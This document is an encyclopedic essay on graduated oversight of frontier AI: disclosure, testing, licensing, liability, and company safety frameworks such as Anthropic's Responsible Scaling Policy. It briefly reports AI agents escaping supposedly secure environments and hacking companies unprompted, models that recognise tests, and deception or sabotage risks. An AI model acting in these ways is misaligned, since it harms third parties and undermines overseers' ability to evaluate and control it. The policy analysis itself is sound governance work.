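# Graduated Oversight of Frontier AI: Capability Thresholds, Licensing and Testing Before Release

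## The options between free release and a halt to training

Graduated oversight of frontier AI covers the rules that fall between letting each company release what it builds and halting the training of powerful models. These rules range from a duty to publish safety tests to a licence, and they usually bind only the developers of the strongest systems. A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model about as capable as the best in existence. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) treats frontier models as the most capable foundation models, a wider class that takes a great deal of data and computing power to produce and can then run many different applications. Each law defines frontier models differently. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) puts the number of companies working at this level in the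 United States at five to ten, with systems that cost hundreds of millions or billions of dollars to produce.

### From free release to a ban

If no special rule applies, a company that has trained a model stronger than any on the market decides alone how long to test it and whether to release it. Many developers have written safety frameworks that describe what they intend to do. These set capability thresholds, which are levels of tested ability, such as real help in making a biological weapon, at which the framework calls for extra safeguards or a stop. Each company writes its own framework and can change it. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, counted 12 companies that published or updated one in 2025.

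A disclosure law lets the company decide whether to release a model but requires it to publish its framework and test results and to report serious incidents. Outsiders can then compare the company's conduct with its promises, and legislators can learn which risks are real before they write anything stricter. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gave that reason for backing disclosure laws in California, New York and Illinois. By June 2026 he thought disclosure alone was no longer enough, as he wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential*.

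Registration goes a little further by requiring the company to tell an authority that the model exists and to file facts about it, such as who trained it and what it is for. In principle the company does not need the authority's consent, but if officials can reject the filing, registration is in effect a licence.

The next option is to require testing by outsiders. A pre-deployment evaluation tests a model for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards before its release or first use. Companies run such tests themselves, and a testing rule would have a government body or an independent firm test the model as well. The tester may have no power beyond writing a report, but even a request can change a launch. *AISN #77*, a Center for AI Safety newsletter (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026), reports that in the summer of 2026 OpenAI limited the first preview of its GPT-5.6 model to "trusted partners"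 at the US government's request, to allow time for assessments. The public launch followed on July 9.

Under a licensing rule, a developer may not train or release a model without permission from an authority, so the model stays off the market if an official refuses or does not answer. Licensing requires institutions and rules that a disclosure law does not. According to Stanford HAI's policy brief *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem*, a licensing regime needs a dedicated agency, eligibility criteria and standards for testing before market entry, which would take months if not years to set up. The brief also warns that the burden could fall hardest on developers with few resources and leave the market to a handful of rich ones.

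The strictest option is a legal ban on training. The ban may cover every model above a certain size, or it may last only until somebody shows how to build such models safely.

Actual proposals combine these options. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) asks Congress for risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside the companies, a speed limit on AI systems that build their own successors, and a slower pace for the whole frontier. His proposal includes a conditional ban, which would block the training or deployment of models at certain capability thresholds unless safety and security have improved to match (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*).

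People who reject free release distrust the incentives of AI companies. A few companies are racing for customers and investors, which Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, calls "a recipe for the worst possible outcomes". He extends this criticism to Amodei, whose company was leading the race when Amodei proposed slowing it.

Opponents of a halt reply that it would not last and would sacrifice too much. Amodei argues that authoritarian states would build the technology first, that people would lose large benefits in medicine and elsewhere, and that careful developers can make AI safe. Advocates of a halt dispute all three claims, especially the last.

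### The risks the rules address

Bengio and colleagues wrote their assessment with guidance from more than 100 experts, including nominees from over 30 countries. They sort the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks.

Malicious use, or misuse, means that a person deliberately uses a model to cause harm. Cyberattacks are the best documented of the severe cases. In one competition, an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software, and criminal groups and state-linked attackers already use such tools. The risk from biological weapons is harder to judge. In 2025, several developers released models with additional safeguards because they could not rule out through testing that the models would help a novice build such a weapon. It remains unclear how much the difficulty of getting materials and doing the laboratory work still limits a novice.

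AI systems can malfunction and cause harm without anyone intending it. Ordinary malfunctions include invented facts, faulty code and bad advice, which matter more when the model acts on its own and nobody steps in before the damage is done. The extreme case is loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear path to regaining it. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues judged that the systems of the time lacked the capabilities for this but were improving in relevant areas. *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the following summer, AI agents from both OpenAI and Anthropic reached the internet from supposedly secure internal environments and hacked into companies. These break-ins fell far short of loss of control, but the agents attacked real companies without any user telling them to.

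Systemic risks, such as job losses or growing dependence on AI for decisions, come from the wide use of AI across society. Rules for frontier models mostly leave these risks to other laws. The European Union's AI Act uses "systemic risk" differently, to mean large-scale harm from the most capable models. That is close to what American bills call catastrophic risk, which means mass casualties, typically more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage.

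A rule that suits one risk may do nothing for another, or may backfire. *AI Regulation*, a law paper on disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing, gives an example from biosecurity. A government restricts large language models to keep instructions for weapons from spreading. People who want the instructions move to smaller, proprietary models, where the authorities can no longer see what they are doing. Meanwhile, poor laboratory safety rules, which were also part of the danger, get no attention.

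### Rules before harm and liability after it

A company that releases its models freely is still subject to liability under ordinary law. If a model injures someone, a court may order the company to pay damages, and that prospect gives it a reason to take care. Liability applies after harm has occurred, while disclosure, testing and licensing requirements apply beforehand, even to models that may never have hurt anyone.

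In the standard economic treatment, *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, Shavell (1983) argues that the choice between liability and regulation depends on four factors: whether the regulator or the private party knows more about the risk, whether the party could pay for the full harm, whether it would be sued at all, and how much each system costs to run.

Two considerations favour liability for frontier AI. Developers know their models better than any regulator does, and a court has to act only when something has gone wrong, whereas a regulator has to examine every model, including the harmless ones.

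The other two, a developer's limited ability to pay and its chance of escaping a suit, point the opposite way. Suppose a developer worth $10 billion has a model with a one in a hundred chance of causing $200 billion in damage. The expected harm is $2 billion, but the company can lose no more than it owns, so its own expected loss is $100 million. It therefore has no financial reason to spend $500 million on a safeguard that would remove the danger, although society would gain four times the cost. The chance of escaping a suit weakens the incentive further. Victims of a cyberattack may never learn which model the attacker used, and the developer of an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, does not see how people use it either.

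*A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1984) shows that neither liability nor regulation alone reduces risk to the right level, because the regulator lacks knowledge and the incentive from liability is too weak. Using both is generally better. Amodei likewise argues that AI regulation should add to liability, and that a company that has complied with the regulation should still answer in court for carelessness. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), Mowshowitz agrees with Amodei on this point but finds Anthropic's safety standards "woefully inadequate".

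Any rule made in advance has a weakness because the people who write it have to guess. Bengio and colleagues call this the evidence dilemma. A government that acts early may entrench measures that do not work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave people unprotected.

### Where in a model's life a rule can act

Before training there is no model to test, but the developer knows roughly how much computing power it will use. Many rules therefore start from a compute threshold, an amount of computing used in training, counted in operations (such as 10^25 or 10^26), above which the rule applies. Compute is only a proxy for danger. SB 1047, a California bill of 2024, set its threshold at 10^26. The governor vetoed it that September, the same month OpenAI released o1-mini. That model almost certainly fell below the threshold, yet Ball and Ramakrishnan note that it could beat many frontier models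 at mathematics and coding. A rule at this stage can require a licence, a safety plan or a delay. In November 2026 Anthropic voluntarily put off training its latest model by at least six weeks to strengthen security and alignment (making the system act in line with human intentions). It also moved more than 100 staff to safety work, according to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*.

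If a model acquires a tendency to deceive, it will probably do so during training. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that this is also when an examiner can tell least about what the model is able to do. Rules for this stage therefore tend to focus on the developer's conduct, such as whether it vets its staff and guards its algorithms and the unfinished model against theft, rather than on the model's properties.

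Internal deployment is a developer's use of a model inside the company, before or without public release. A rule that applies only from release does not cover it. Ball and Ramakrishnan give the example of a developer that uses a powerful unreleased model to trade on the financial markets, and a worse case in which a misaligned model helps to build its successors and monitor the company's security. In July 2026, OpenAI's internal agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. No release had taken place, so a test before the launch to customers would have come too late to prevent the attack.

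The most familiar rules apply just before public release. A new type of aircraft, for example, may not carry passengers until an authority has certified it. Passing a test is weaker evidence of safety for an AI model than for an aircraft. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evaluation gap", meaning that results before release do not reliably predict what a model will do in the world, and they report that models have become more likely to distinguish a test from real use.

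After release, an authority can require incident reports and continued monitoring, and it can order the company to restrict the model or take it down. Ball and Ramakrishnan liken AI to banking rather than to drugs. A drug does not usually become more dangerous because of something its maker does after it leaves the factory, but one failure inside a bank can make a safe product risky overnight. An AI service likewise becomes riskier as users find new ways around its safeguards. An authority has almost none of these options for open-weight models, because nobody can recall the copies, so a government that wants a say over them has to have it before release.

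### Four questions for any rule

Two laws that both go by the name of "testing" may have little in common. Four questions bring out the differences.

- What triggers the rule? It may be a feature of the model, such as training compute or a tested ability, or a use, such as hiring. It may also be a feature of the company. Ball and Ramakrishnan prefer this last type and offer sample wording that covers anyone who spends more than $1 billion a year on advanced AI research.
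- What does it demand? This can be a published document, a notice to an authority, a test, a particular safeguard or a wait for permission.
- Who decides? The company may judge its own model, or the judgement may lie with a government body, a court or an independent verification organisation, which is a private body that the government licenses to assess developers or their models.
- What follows a breach? The developer may face a fine, a lawsuit, an order to withdraw the model, or only bad publicity.

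Amodei's proposal of June 2026 would apply to models trained with more than a set amount of compute. A qualified third party would test each model for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The company would also have to protect the model against theft and report incidents promptly. The government would decide in light of the tester's assessment, and could block a model whose risks it found unacceptable. The proposal includes no penalty for a developer that never submits a model for testing. By contrast, SB 1047 would not have required an official to approve a model, but California's attorney general could have sued for damages if a developer broke its duties and a disaster followed.

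## Proposals to license AI developers, 2023 to 2025

On 16 May 2023, six months after the release of ChatGPT, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Senate subcommittee that the government should license the most powerful AI systems. Amodei, whose main competitor was OpenAI, made a similar request three years later, when he asked Congress for a power to block dangerous models. Between 2023 and 2025, senators, researchers and campaigners worked out what a licence might involve, but the only measure that took effect was a reporting requirement, which lasted fifteen months.

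### The Senate hearing and the Blumenthal-Hawley framework

Altman gave his plan when Senator John Kennedy asked each witness for two or three rules in plain English. In the U.S. Senate's official transcript, *Senate Hearing 118-037*, Altman proposes an agency that would license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and could take the licence away. A model would have to pass specific tests before deployment, such as whether it can copy itself and escape onto the internet. Experts independent of both the company and the agency would also audit the model.

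Altman did not want the licence to cover models like those of 2023. He told Senator Mazie Hirono that he had in mind artificial general intelligence, AI that can match people at most intellectual work, and that it might take a long time to arrive. When Senator Jon Ossoff asked where to draw the line, Altman said that a compute threshold would be easiest and a capability threshold more accurate. His examples of such capabilities were manipulating people's beliefs and helping to create new biological agents. Start-ups, researchers and open-source developers below the line would face lighter rules.

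Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, wanted a safety review before any wide release, like the one the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) carries out for medicines. He believed someone outside the company should examine any product meant for 100 million people before its release, even if it fell short of general intelligence. Christina Montgomery of IBM preferred rules for particular uses of AI, such as in elections, and thought existing regulators could enforce most of them.

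Senator Josh Hawley, the subcommittee's senior Republican, doubted that an agency would help. He said agencies usually end up controlled by the companies they regulate, and suggested letting injured people sue instead. Four months later, he and the Democratic chairman, Richard Blumenthal, proposed a legislative framework that included both an agency and a right to sue.

The text from Senator Blumenthal's office would require companies that develop sophisticated general-purpose models, or models for high-risk uses such as facial recognition, to register with an independent oversight body. To hold a licence, a developer would need programmes for risk management, pre-deployment testing, data governance and incident reporting. The body could audit applicants, and state attorneys general might share its enforcement powers. Its staff would follow strict conflict-of-interest rules, which were meant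 to address Hawley's concern about regulatory capture. People harmed by an AI system could go to court.

The senators' proposal was wider than Altman's plan. They gave GPT-4, which was already on the market, as an example of a model that needed a licence, and the facial-recognition clause would have covered companies that were not developing frontier models. The proposal was only an outline, with no threshold, list of tests or deadline for the oversight body's decisions, and Congress did not enact it.

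### Standards first, then licences

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., 2023) had set out a more careful design that July. Its 24 contributors came from universities, think tanks, a law firm and AI developers, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The paper describes three difficulties: dangerous abilities can appear in a model without warning, a developer cannot reliably prevent misuse once a model is in wide use, and models spread quickly through theft, leaks and open release. It therefore calls for rules that cover development as well as release.

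The proposals begin with safety standards, because a licence means little until someone has decided what the holder must do. Developers would assess each model for dangerous abilities and for controllability, or how reliably it does what its user or developer intends. Outside experts would examine it too. The results would determine how the company may release the model. A model with no severe risks would need no special restrictions. If the assessment is inconclusive, the company might release the model but monitor it closely for a period such as 12 months. A model that can help design vaccines but could also help a pathogen escape immunity might go only to customers whose identity the company has checked. If nobody can reduce a severe risk with enough confidence, the company should not release the model and should consider deleting it.

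The government would also need to know what companies are building. Anderljung and colleagues suggest registration, mandatory reports, audits and protection for whistleblowers, since a regulator that does not understand the technology may regulate the wrong things. The reports would need protection from spies and thieves.

A government could start with voluntary certification to get companies to comply with standards, then create a supervisory authority that fines offenders or shuts them out of the market. Those penalties follow a breach, whereas licensing would require developers to get permission beforehand. Anderljung and colleagues distinguish two kinds of licence. A deployment licence would let a developer release a model widely once it had shown that the model met the standards. A development licence would let it train the model, on conditions such as security against theft and a risk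 assessment before each training run. Development licences are the rarer kind in other industries, but American laboratories that hold certain dangerous pathogens must register with the government, submit to security checks and accept inspections.

The same contributors had serious doubts about licensing. They thought it justified only for the riskiest activities, where evidence suggests possible large-scale harm and weaker rules look inadequate, and they warned that it could be too burdensome for the models of 2023. Rules written too early might lock in poor tests and slow safety research. A regulator with too few experts could fall under the companies' influence, and even a well-staffed one could strengthen incumbents. The contributors also admitted that their definition of a frontier model was too imprecise for a law.

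### Approval on the model of aircraft and medicines

*Certified Safe* (2024) sets out a full procedure for the deployment and development licence. It starts from approval regulation, a form of licensing in which the regulator bases its decision on experiments that demonstrate the product's safety.

In the United States, an aircraft maker first presents a proposed design to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). After the maker formally applies, it works with the FAA to design tests for prototypes, first on the ground, under heavy loads and extreme conditions, and then in flight. Once the FAA has verified that the aircraft meets federal rules, the company may build and sell aircraft of that design. A drug maker studies dosing and toxicity, then runs clinical trials in several phases, with thousands of patients. Reviewers at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) have six to ten months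 to decide on the application. Both agencies continue to monitor products after approval.

In 1937 an American company sold a liquid form of an antibacterial drug after checking its flavour, appearance and fragrance, but not its toxicity. It contained a poison used as antifreeze, and more than 100 people died. In response, Congress passed a law in 1938 requiring makers to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug, though it gave the FDA only 60 days to refuse. The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) stresses the incentive that this power to refuse creates: a drug maker cannot sell its product without satisfying the regulator, whereas a rich technology company can treat fines as a yearly expense.

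The procedure in *Certified Safe* follows the FAA's most closely:

1. A company that plans to train a model above a large compute threshold applies for a training authorisation. It describes the model, gives a timetable, estimates how the model's abilities will develop and shows that its security measures are in place.
2. During training, which the regulator monitors, the regulator lists the requirements for release and the company plans a set of experiments to meet each one.
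3. After training, the company carries out the experiments and the regulator checks the results.
4. If the model passes, the regulator issues a deployment card, which sets the conditions of release and the safeguards the company must maintain afterwards.

The industry suits this scheme in some ways. Training a frontier model already cost more than $100 million in 2024, so the regulator would have few applicants, and they all build models in much the same sequence. *Certified Safe* also points to the safety record of American commercial aviation, which had two deaths between 2010 and 2024. That figure excludes the 346 people killed abroad in two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, which the FAA had certified.

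The first weakness in the comparison with aircraft is testing. Engineers know what load a wing must bear and how to measure it. AI evaluators usually pick an undesirable behaviour and try to elicit it with improvised methods. If they fail, the model may be harmless, or they may have missed the right prompt. Anderljung and colleagues wanted tests that were standardised, objective and strongly indicative of danger, but conceded that the methods of 2023 lacked many of these qualities. *Certified Safe* lists five main obstacles to its own proposal, including the need for reliable experiments and for a complete list of the requirements those experiments should test.

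There is also no agreed standard for how safe a model must be. Reviewers can weigh a medicine's side effects against its benefits for patients with a particular illness, but a general-purpose model has no single use to judge it by. Its danger also depends partly on how easily people could get the same help elsewhere and how good society's defences are. In July 2026, the Cato Institute made this complaint about the White House's vetting of new models, writing that no one knew what would make them safe enough to release.

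Finally, unlike a pill, an AI model changes after approval, when the developer updates it or users connect it to new tools. Marcus told the senators that a few weeks after OpenAI let ChatGPT work with plugins, somebody built Auto-GPT, open-source software that gave AI systems access to the internet and to source code. A review of ChatGPT alone would not have covered it. Anderljung and colleagues suggest that reviews continue after approval, with a lighter assessment every three months or so and another before each large update.

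### Executive Order 14110

President Joe Biden adopted a much weaker measure on 30 October 2023. Executive Order 14110 required developers to notify the federal government about models trained with more than 10^26 operations, to share the results of their safety tests and to describe how they protected the models against theft. Officials had no power to refuse permission. Biden used the Defense Production Act of 1950 to impose these requirements without Congress, but a licensing agency would have needed a new law.

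When *Certified Safe* appeared in August 2024, no model had crossed the threshold. President Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025, so there was little time to learn whether the reporting rule worked. Tom Wheeler, who chaired the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) from 2013 to 2017, had used the order to argue in Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer* (2024) that a government could require companies to have testers attack their models to find flaws, without licensing anyone.

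### Why licensing lost support

Suspicion of the companies' motives did much to weaken support for licensing. In 2023 Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, accused Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind of attempting "a regulatory capture of the AI industry", as Futurism reported. He meant that they were using fear of AI to obtain rules that would shut out competitors. The Federalist Society's *Biden's EO on AI Regulation Could Birth Monopolists* applied his warning even to the executive order, which did not require licenses. Meta had its own interest in the matter, since it had built its strategy on giving its models away.

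People with no such stake made the charge too. Howard argued in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) that strict licensing would concentrate power and was likely to be ineffective or counterproductive. Wheeler had experience of licensing from the FCC, which oversees more than three million licences to use the radio spectrum. Broadcasters were supposed to provide a diversity of voices in return for their licences, but over the years the industry got those duties weakened or removed. Wheeler also recalled a pirate station run from a Brooklyn attic with a laptop and a cheap transmitter, and he expected people to build "pirate AI" on free models.

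*Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*, an essay of June 2023, argues that licensing might work for a few years, but that falling costs would then let too many people train equally capable models for anyone to police them. Training an image classifier of constant quality became 44 times cheaper between 2012 and 2019, and the essay puts the cost of training Falcon, then among the best open models, at under $1 million. It also argues that licensing would leave thousands of applications dependent on a few models and exposed to the same security flaws.

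Altman had tried to answer the charge of self-interest in advance. He told the senators that regulatory pressure should fall on OpenAI, Google and the few others in the lead, and that a burden his company could manage might be too much for a smaller one. Anderljung and colleagues proposed subsidies for small developers. Some supporters of licensing, including Marcus and Jason Matheny, head of the research organisation RAND, had no models to sell. The danger could also be real even if a company wanted to keep out competitors.

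This reply is strongest while frontier models are so expensive to train that cost excludes newcomers even without licensing, and it weakens as training gets cheaper. Altman said that a compute threshold might have to come down as algorithms improved. Lowering it would cover the start-ups and open-source developers he had promised to spare, while leaving it fixed would miss models with the abilities that had justified the licence. Both sides argued mostly from other industries and had no licensed AI market whose concentration they could measure.

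The retreat came despite public support. Anderljung and colleagues cite polls in which 52% of Americans, and later 70%, supported government approval of certain AI systems before release. But in an online discussion of *Frontier AI Regulation*, one advocate warned that loud calls from industry for burdensome rules could backfire because people would suspect an ulterior motive.

By 2025 politicians had also turned to competition with China. In 2023 Altman had mentioned falling behind China as one danger of a badly run agency. On 8 May 2025 Altman, previously the industry's best-known supporter of licensing, returned to the Senate for a hearing about winning the AI race and asked instead for "sensible regulation" that "does not slow us down". Goldman (2025) noted in *Sam Altman urges lawmakers against regulations that could 'slow down' U.S* that AI safety had come up dozens of times in Altman's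 earlier testimony but was almost absent this time.

### ControlAI's three licences

Campaigners who wanted much stricter rules than Altman's took up the idea of licensing. In 2025 ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns against the development of superintelligence, proposed a national regulator with three kinds of licence in *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*.

- A training licence permits a developer to train a model with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in Biden's order. The applicant must submit a plan for managing the risks, including how it would shut the system down.
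- A compute licence permits a cloud provider or data centre to operate more than 10^17 operations per second of computing capacity. The operator must track its hardware and check who its customers are.
- An application licence permits a developer to build a product on a licensed model, for a declared purpose and sector. Approval is automatic if the product closely resembles a licensed one and adds no significant capability.

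The compute licence is meant to catch people who never apply for the training licence. A data centre exactly at the licence's threshold would need more than three years to perform 10^25 operations, so the rule would cover facilities far too small to train a frontier model quickly on their own. The application licence is broader still, because it would cover even a start-up that only builds on somebody else's model, the kind of company Altman had wanted to leave alone.

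Even with a licence, developers of any size could not build AI that surpasses human intelligence in general tasks, improves other AI systems or escapes its designated environment. They would also need a sound argument that a system will not use its dangerous capabilities. ControlAI's version for governments outside the United States would let the regulator withdraw the licences of developers who break these prohibitions, delete their systems and prosecute them. The scheme combines a licence for powerful models with a ban on the most powerful, and a regulator would have to recognise "superintelligence" when even the narrower tests in *Certified Safe* do not yet exist. The MONITOR Act brought licensing back to Congress.

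## Capability thresholds set by the companies

In September 2023, Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which promised stricter safeguards once its models reached certain levels of ability. Senators Blumenthal and Hawley proposed a licensing body the same month. Other companies wrote safety frameworks too, and at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen committed to doing so. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, had put forward the idea of such frameworks in 2023. Its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the twelve that existed in December 2025.

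### How a safety framework works

To write a safety framework, a company picks a danger and works out how a model could contribute to it. The dangers METR found most often are biological weapons, cyberattacks and AI systems that automate AI research. Some companies also cover models that copy themselves across servers, manipulate people on a large scale or deceive their developers.

The company then sets a capability threshold for each danger and tests whether its models have reached it. The tests need to bring out everything a model can do. A model that refuses to discuss a pathogen may still be able to answer questions about it in detail, and someone who stole the model could train the refusals away. Seven of the twelve companies commit to testing in a way that does not underestimate what their models can do.

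The wrong people could get access to a dangerous model as customers or by stealing it, so the precautions take two forms. Deployment safeguards, such as filters and identity checks, limit what customers can do with the model. Security measures protect the model's weights, its trained parameters, from theft, because a thief could run a copy without the company's filters. All twelve companies describe deployment safeguards and eleven describe security for the weights, but only eight say when they would stop developing a model.

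xAI and Magic rely heavily on benchmark scores, while most of the others describe their thresholds in words. A score is easy to check, but a model can do well or badly on a benchmark for reasons that have little to do with the danger. A phrase such as "significantly help" is closer to what people fear, but the company has to decide what it means.

### From test to decision: Anthropic's ASL-3 safeguards

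Anthropic's early policy sorted safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. ASL-2 applied to its weaker models and the stricter ASL-3 to more capable ones. One threshold for moving a model to ASL-3 was CBRN-3, named after chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A model reached this threshold if it could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain such a weapon and use it.

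Nobody can test this directly, because that would mean asking volunteers to build a weapon, so Anthropic used substitutes. As METR describes, it ran uplift trials for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, to examine how much access to the model helps novices. It also tested how far the model could automate acquiring a pathogen and how accurately the model answered LAB-Bench, a public set of biology questions.

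Such tests could not show whether a stronger model had reached the threshold. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it had not established that the model had reached CBRN-3, but it could no longer rule this out, so it activated the ASL-3 safeguards as a precaution.

The main new safeguard was a set of classifiers, programs that check users' messages and the model's answers and block material on chemical and biological weapons. Trusted users can get exemptions. Anthropic also pays outsiders who find ways around the classifiers, and it tightened its security against theft of the weights. The safeguards against misuse are meant mainly to stop people with fairly modest resources and expertise. In a later review of its policy, Anthropic (2026) wrote that it had been able to introduce all this alone and at reasonable cost.

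More testing has not settled how much biological risk Anthropic's models pose. The company reports that its models now pass most of the biology tests it can run quickly, so it cannot argue strongly that the risk is low. Passing these tests does not prove that the risk is high, since a novice would still have to do the laboratory work. Anthropic supported a large trial in a real laboratory, but the results were ambiguous. Such studies also take so long that stronger models are available by the time they finish.

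A company can easily justify a precaution that requires little effort, even on doubtful evidence. If the framework had required Anthropic to stop training, the same ambiguous results would have given its staff a reason to continue.

### The three leading frameworks

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July and was still listed as current on 2 December (Anthropic, 2026). The table shows it alongside the OpenAI and Google DeepMind frameworks that METR compared in December 2025.

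| | Anthropic, version 3.4 | OpenAI, version 2 | Google DeepMind, version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangers covered | Chemical and biological weapons; sabotage by misaligned AI; automated research | Biological and chemical weapons; cyberattacks; AI self-improvement | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; automated AI research; misalignment |
| Who decides | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, in some cases with the board and a trust | Company leadership, on the advice of an internal safety group | An internal governance body |
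| If safeguards are not ready | The company promises to delay only in certain competitive situations | No release at the "High" level; at "Critical", safeguards must be in place even during development | The framework includes conditions for halting release and development |

OpenAI uses the level High for models that increase known dangers and Critical for models that create new kinds of danger. In biology, a model reaches High if it can give novices meaningful help in creating a known threat. It reaches Critical if it can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if, once connected to laboratory equipment, it can produce a biological threat from start to finish without a human.

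Measuring how much a model helps also requires a baseline. If a company compared its model with those already on the market, each dangerous release by a rival would make the next model look harmless. OpenAI avoids this by comparing its model with the tools available in 2021, and Google DeepMind by comparing its model with a world without generative AI. For new kinds of chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic uses a world with only the best models of 2023 as its baseline.

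Anthropic's table of thresholds has no separate entry for cyberattacks, although they are the best documented of the severe risks. Its most elaborate threshold concerns AI that does AI research. A model can cross it if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five of theirs. The threshold is also met if the pace of AI progress doubles and automation is a plausible cause.

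In Anthropic's example of the doubling, developers in a normal year use three times as much computing power and their algorithms become three times as efficient, for a ninefold gain. Progress at double speed would fit two such years into one, for an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). Anthropic would still have to judge whether automation caused the speedup or whether the company had hired more people and bought more chips.

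At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, make the final decision. They need approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that elects part of the board, if their case depends heavily on the argument that other companies' models already pose similar risks. Outside experts must review the company's risk assessment if the trust asks for a review, or if a model has crossed the research threshold and the public version of the assessment leaves out important information. The experts may publish their criticisms if the review is public, but they cannot block a model.

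### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic's earlier policy was stricter. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company had committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. It removed that commitment in version 3.0 of the policy, on 24 February 2026.

Anthropic's main reason was competition. It argues that if one developer stops while others carry on, the least careful companies set the pace and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research. An executive told *TIME* that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", a remark quoted in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

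Anthropic had also hoped that evidence of a model crossing a threshold would persuade governments and competitors to adopt safeguards too. But the tests were ambiguous and so provided only weak evidence, and the US government had become more interested in growth and competitiveness than in safety.

Some of the safeguards required at higher levels may also have been infeasible. Anthropic cites a RAND report on protecting model weights, which describes a security level meant to stop the most capable state hackers. RAND judged that level "currently not possible" and thought reaching it would probably require help from the national security community. Anthropic had left its own higher levels largely undefined. It could have defined them loosely enough to ensure compliance, but decided that this would defeat the purpose of the policy.

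The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For AI that automates research, for example, Anthropic recommends that every frontier developer make a strong argument that not even its own chief executive could use the models to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic does not promise to meet that standard if its competitors do not.

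In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz treats the change as a matter of trust, because Anthropic had abandoned a commitment not to go ahead when doing so would be dangerous. Holden Karnofsky, who argued for the change within Anthropic, thinks specific commitments were a mistake from the start and prefers ambitious goals. He was not at the company when it made the commitments.

Whether Anthropic was right to change the policy depends partly on what a pause by one company would achieve. If its competitors are nearly as capable and less careful, a pause may do little for safety. But if a leading company's example influences governments and other companies, giving up the promise to pause removes some of the pressure on them. Anthropic concedes that the situation it fears, in which it stops while others continue without strong safeguards, "has not yet arisen".

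The objection about trust does not depend on that forecast. A promise to stop is most useful when stopping would put a company at a disadvantage to its competitors, and Anthropic cited that disadvantage as a reason to withdraw its promise. If the company had meant the promise to hold only while others did the same, it could have written that condition into the policy in 2023.

Anthropic has kept a limited version of the promise. If it has, or is about to have, a model that crosses the research threshold, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon match it, the company will delay development and deployment until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. This commitment ends if Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. In situations its policy does not cover, the company says only that it "would strongly consider" pausing.

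Anthropic replaced the general promise with more reporting duties. It now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, which also covers some models that it uses only internally. If Anthropic concludes that a new internal model poses much greater risks from sabotage or automated research than any model it has analysed publicly, it must publish an analysis within 30 days. At least 200 employees see the full reports, and staff can report violations of the policy anonymously.

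Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argues in detail that the company's models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe through sabotage. It also lists ways the argument could fail, such as models recognising tests more often than the company believes. The report records that Anthropic had changed two thresholds since the previous report, one for automated AI research and one for new biological and chemical weapons.

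Anthropic also sets itself public goals. In February 2026 it aimed to build, by January 2027, an internal method of finding ways around its weapons classifiers that was at least as effective as all its bug bounty participants combined. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that it reached the goal on 6 October. This gives Karnofsky's approach some support, although Anthropic chose the goal and judged the result itself.

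In November 2026, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up, as Eadicicco reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026). No binding promise required the pause, and the company can decide by itself when to resume.

### Did all three companies retreat?

*The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), extends the criticism to Anthropic's main competitors. ARI says that all three companies have weakened or sidestepped their safety promises within two years and that no outside rule prevented it, but it does not list the instances.

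The claim is correct for Anthropic, which itself contrasts the new policy with its earlier commitment to reduce its models' risks to acceptable levels regardless of what other developers did.

The case against OpenAI is weaker. In version 2 of its framework, published in April 2025, OpenAI said it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to announce any such change and to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. This provision allows OpenAI to loosen its requirements, but it isn't evidence that OpenAI has done so.

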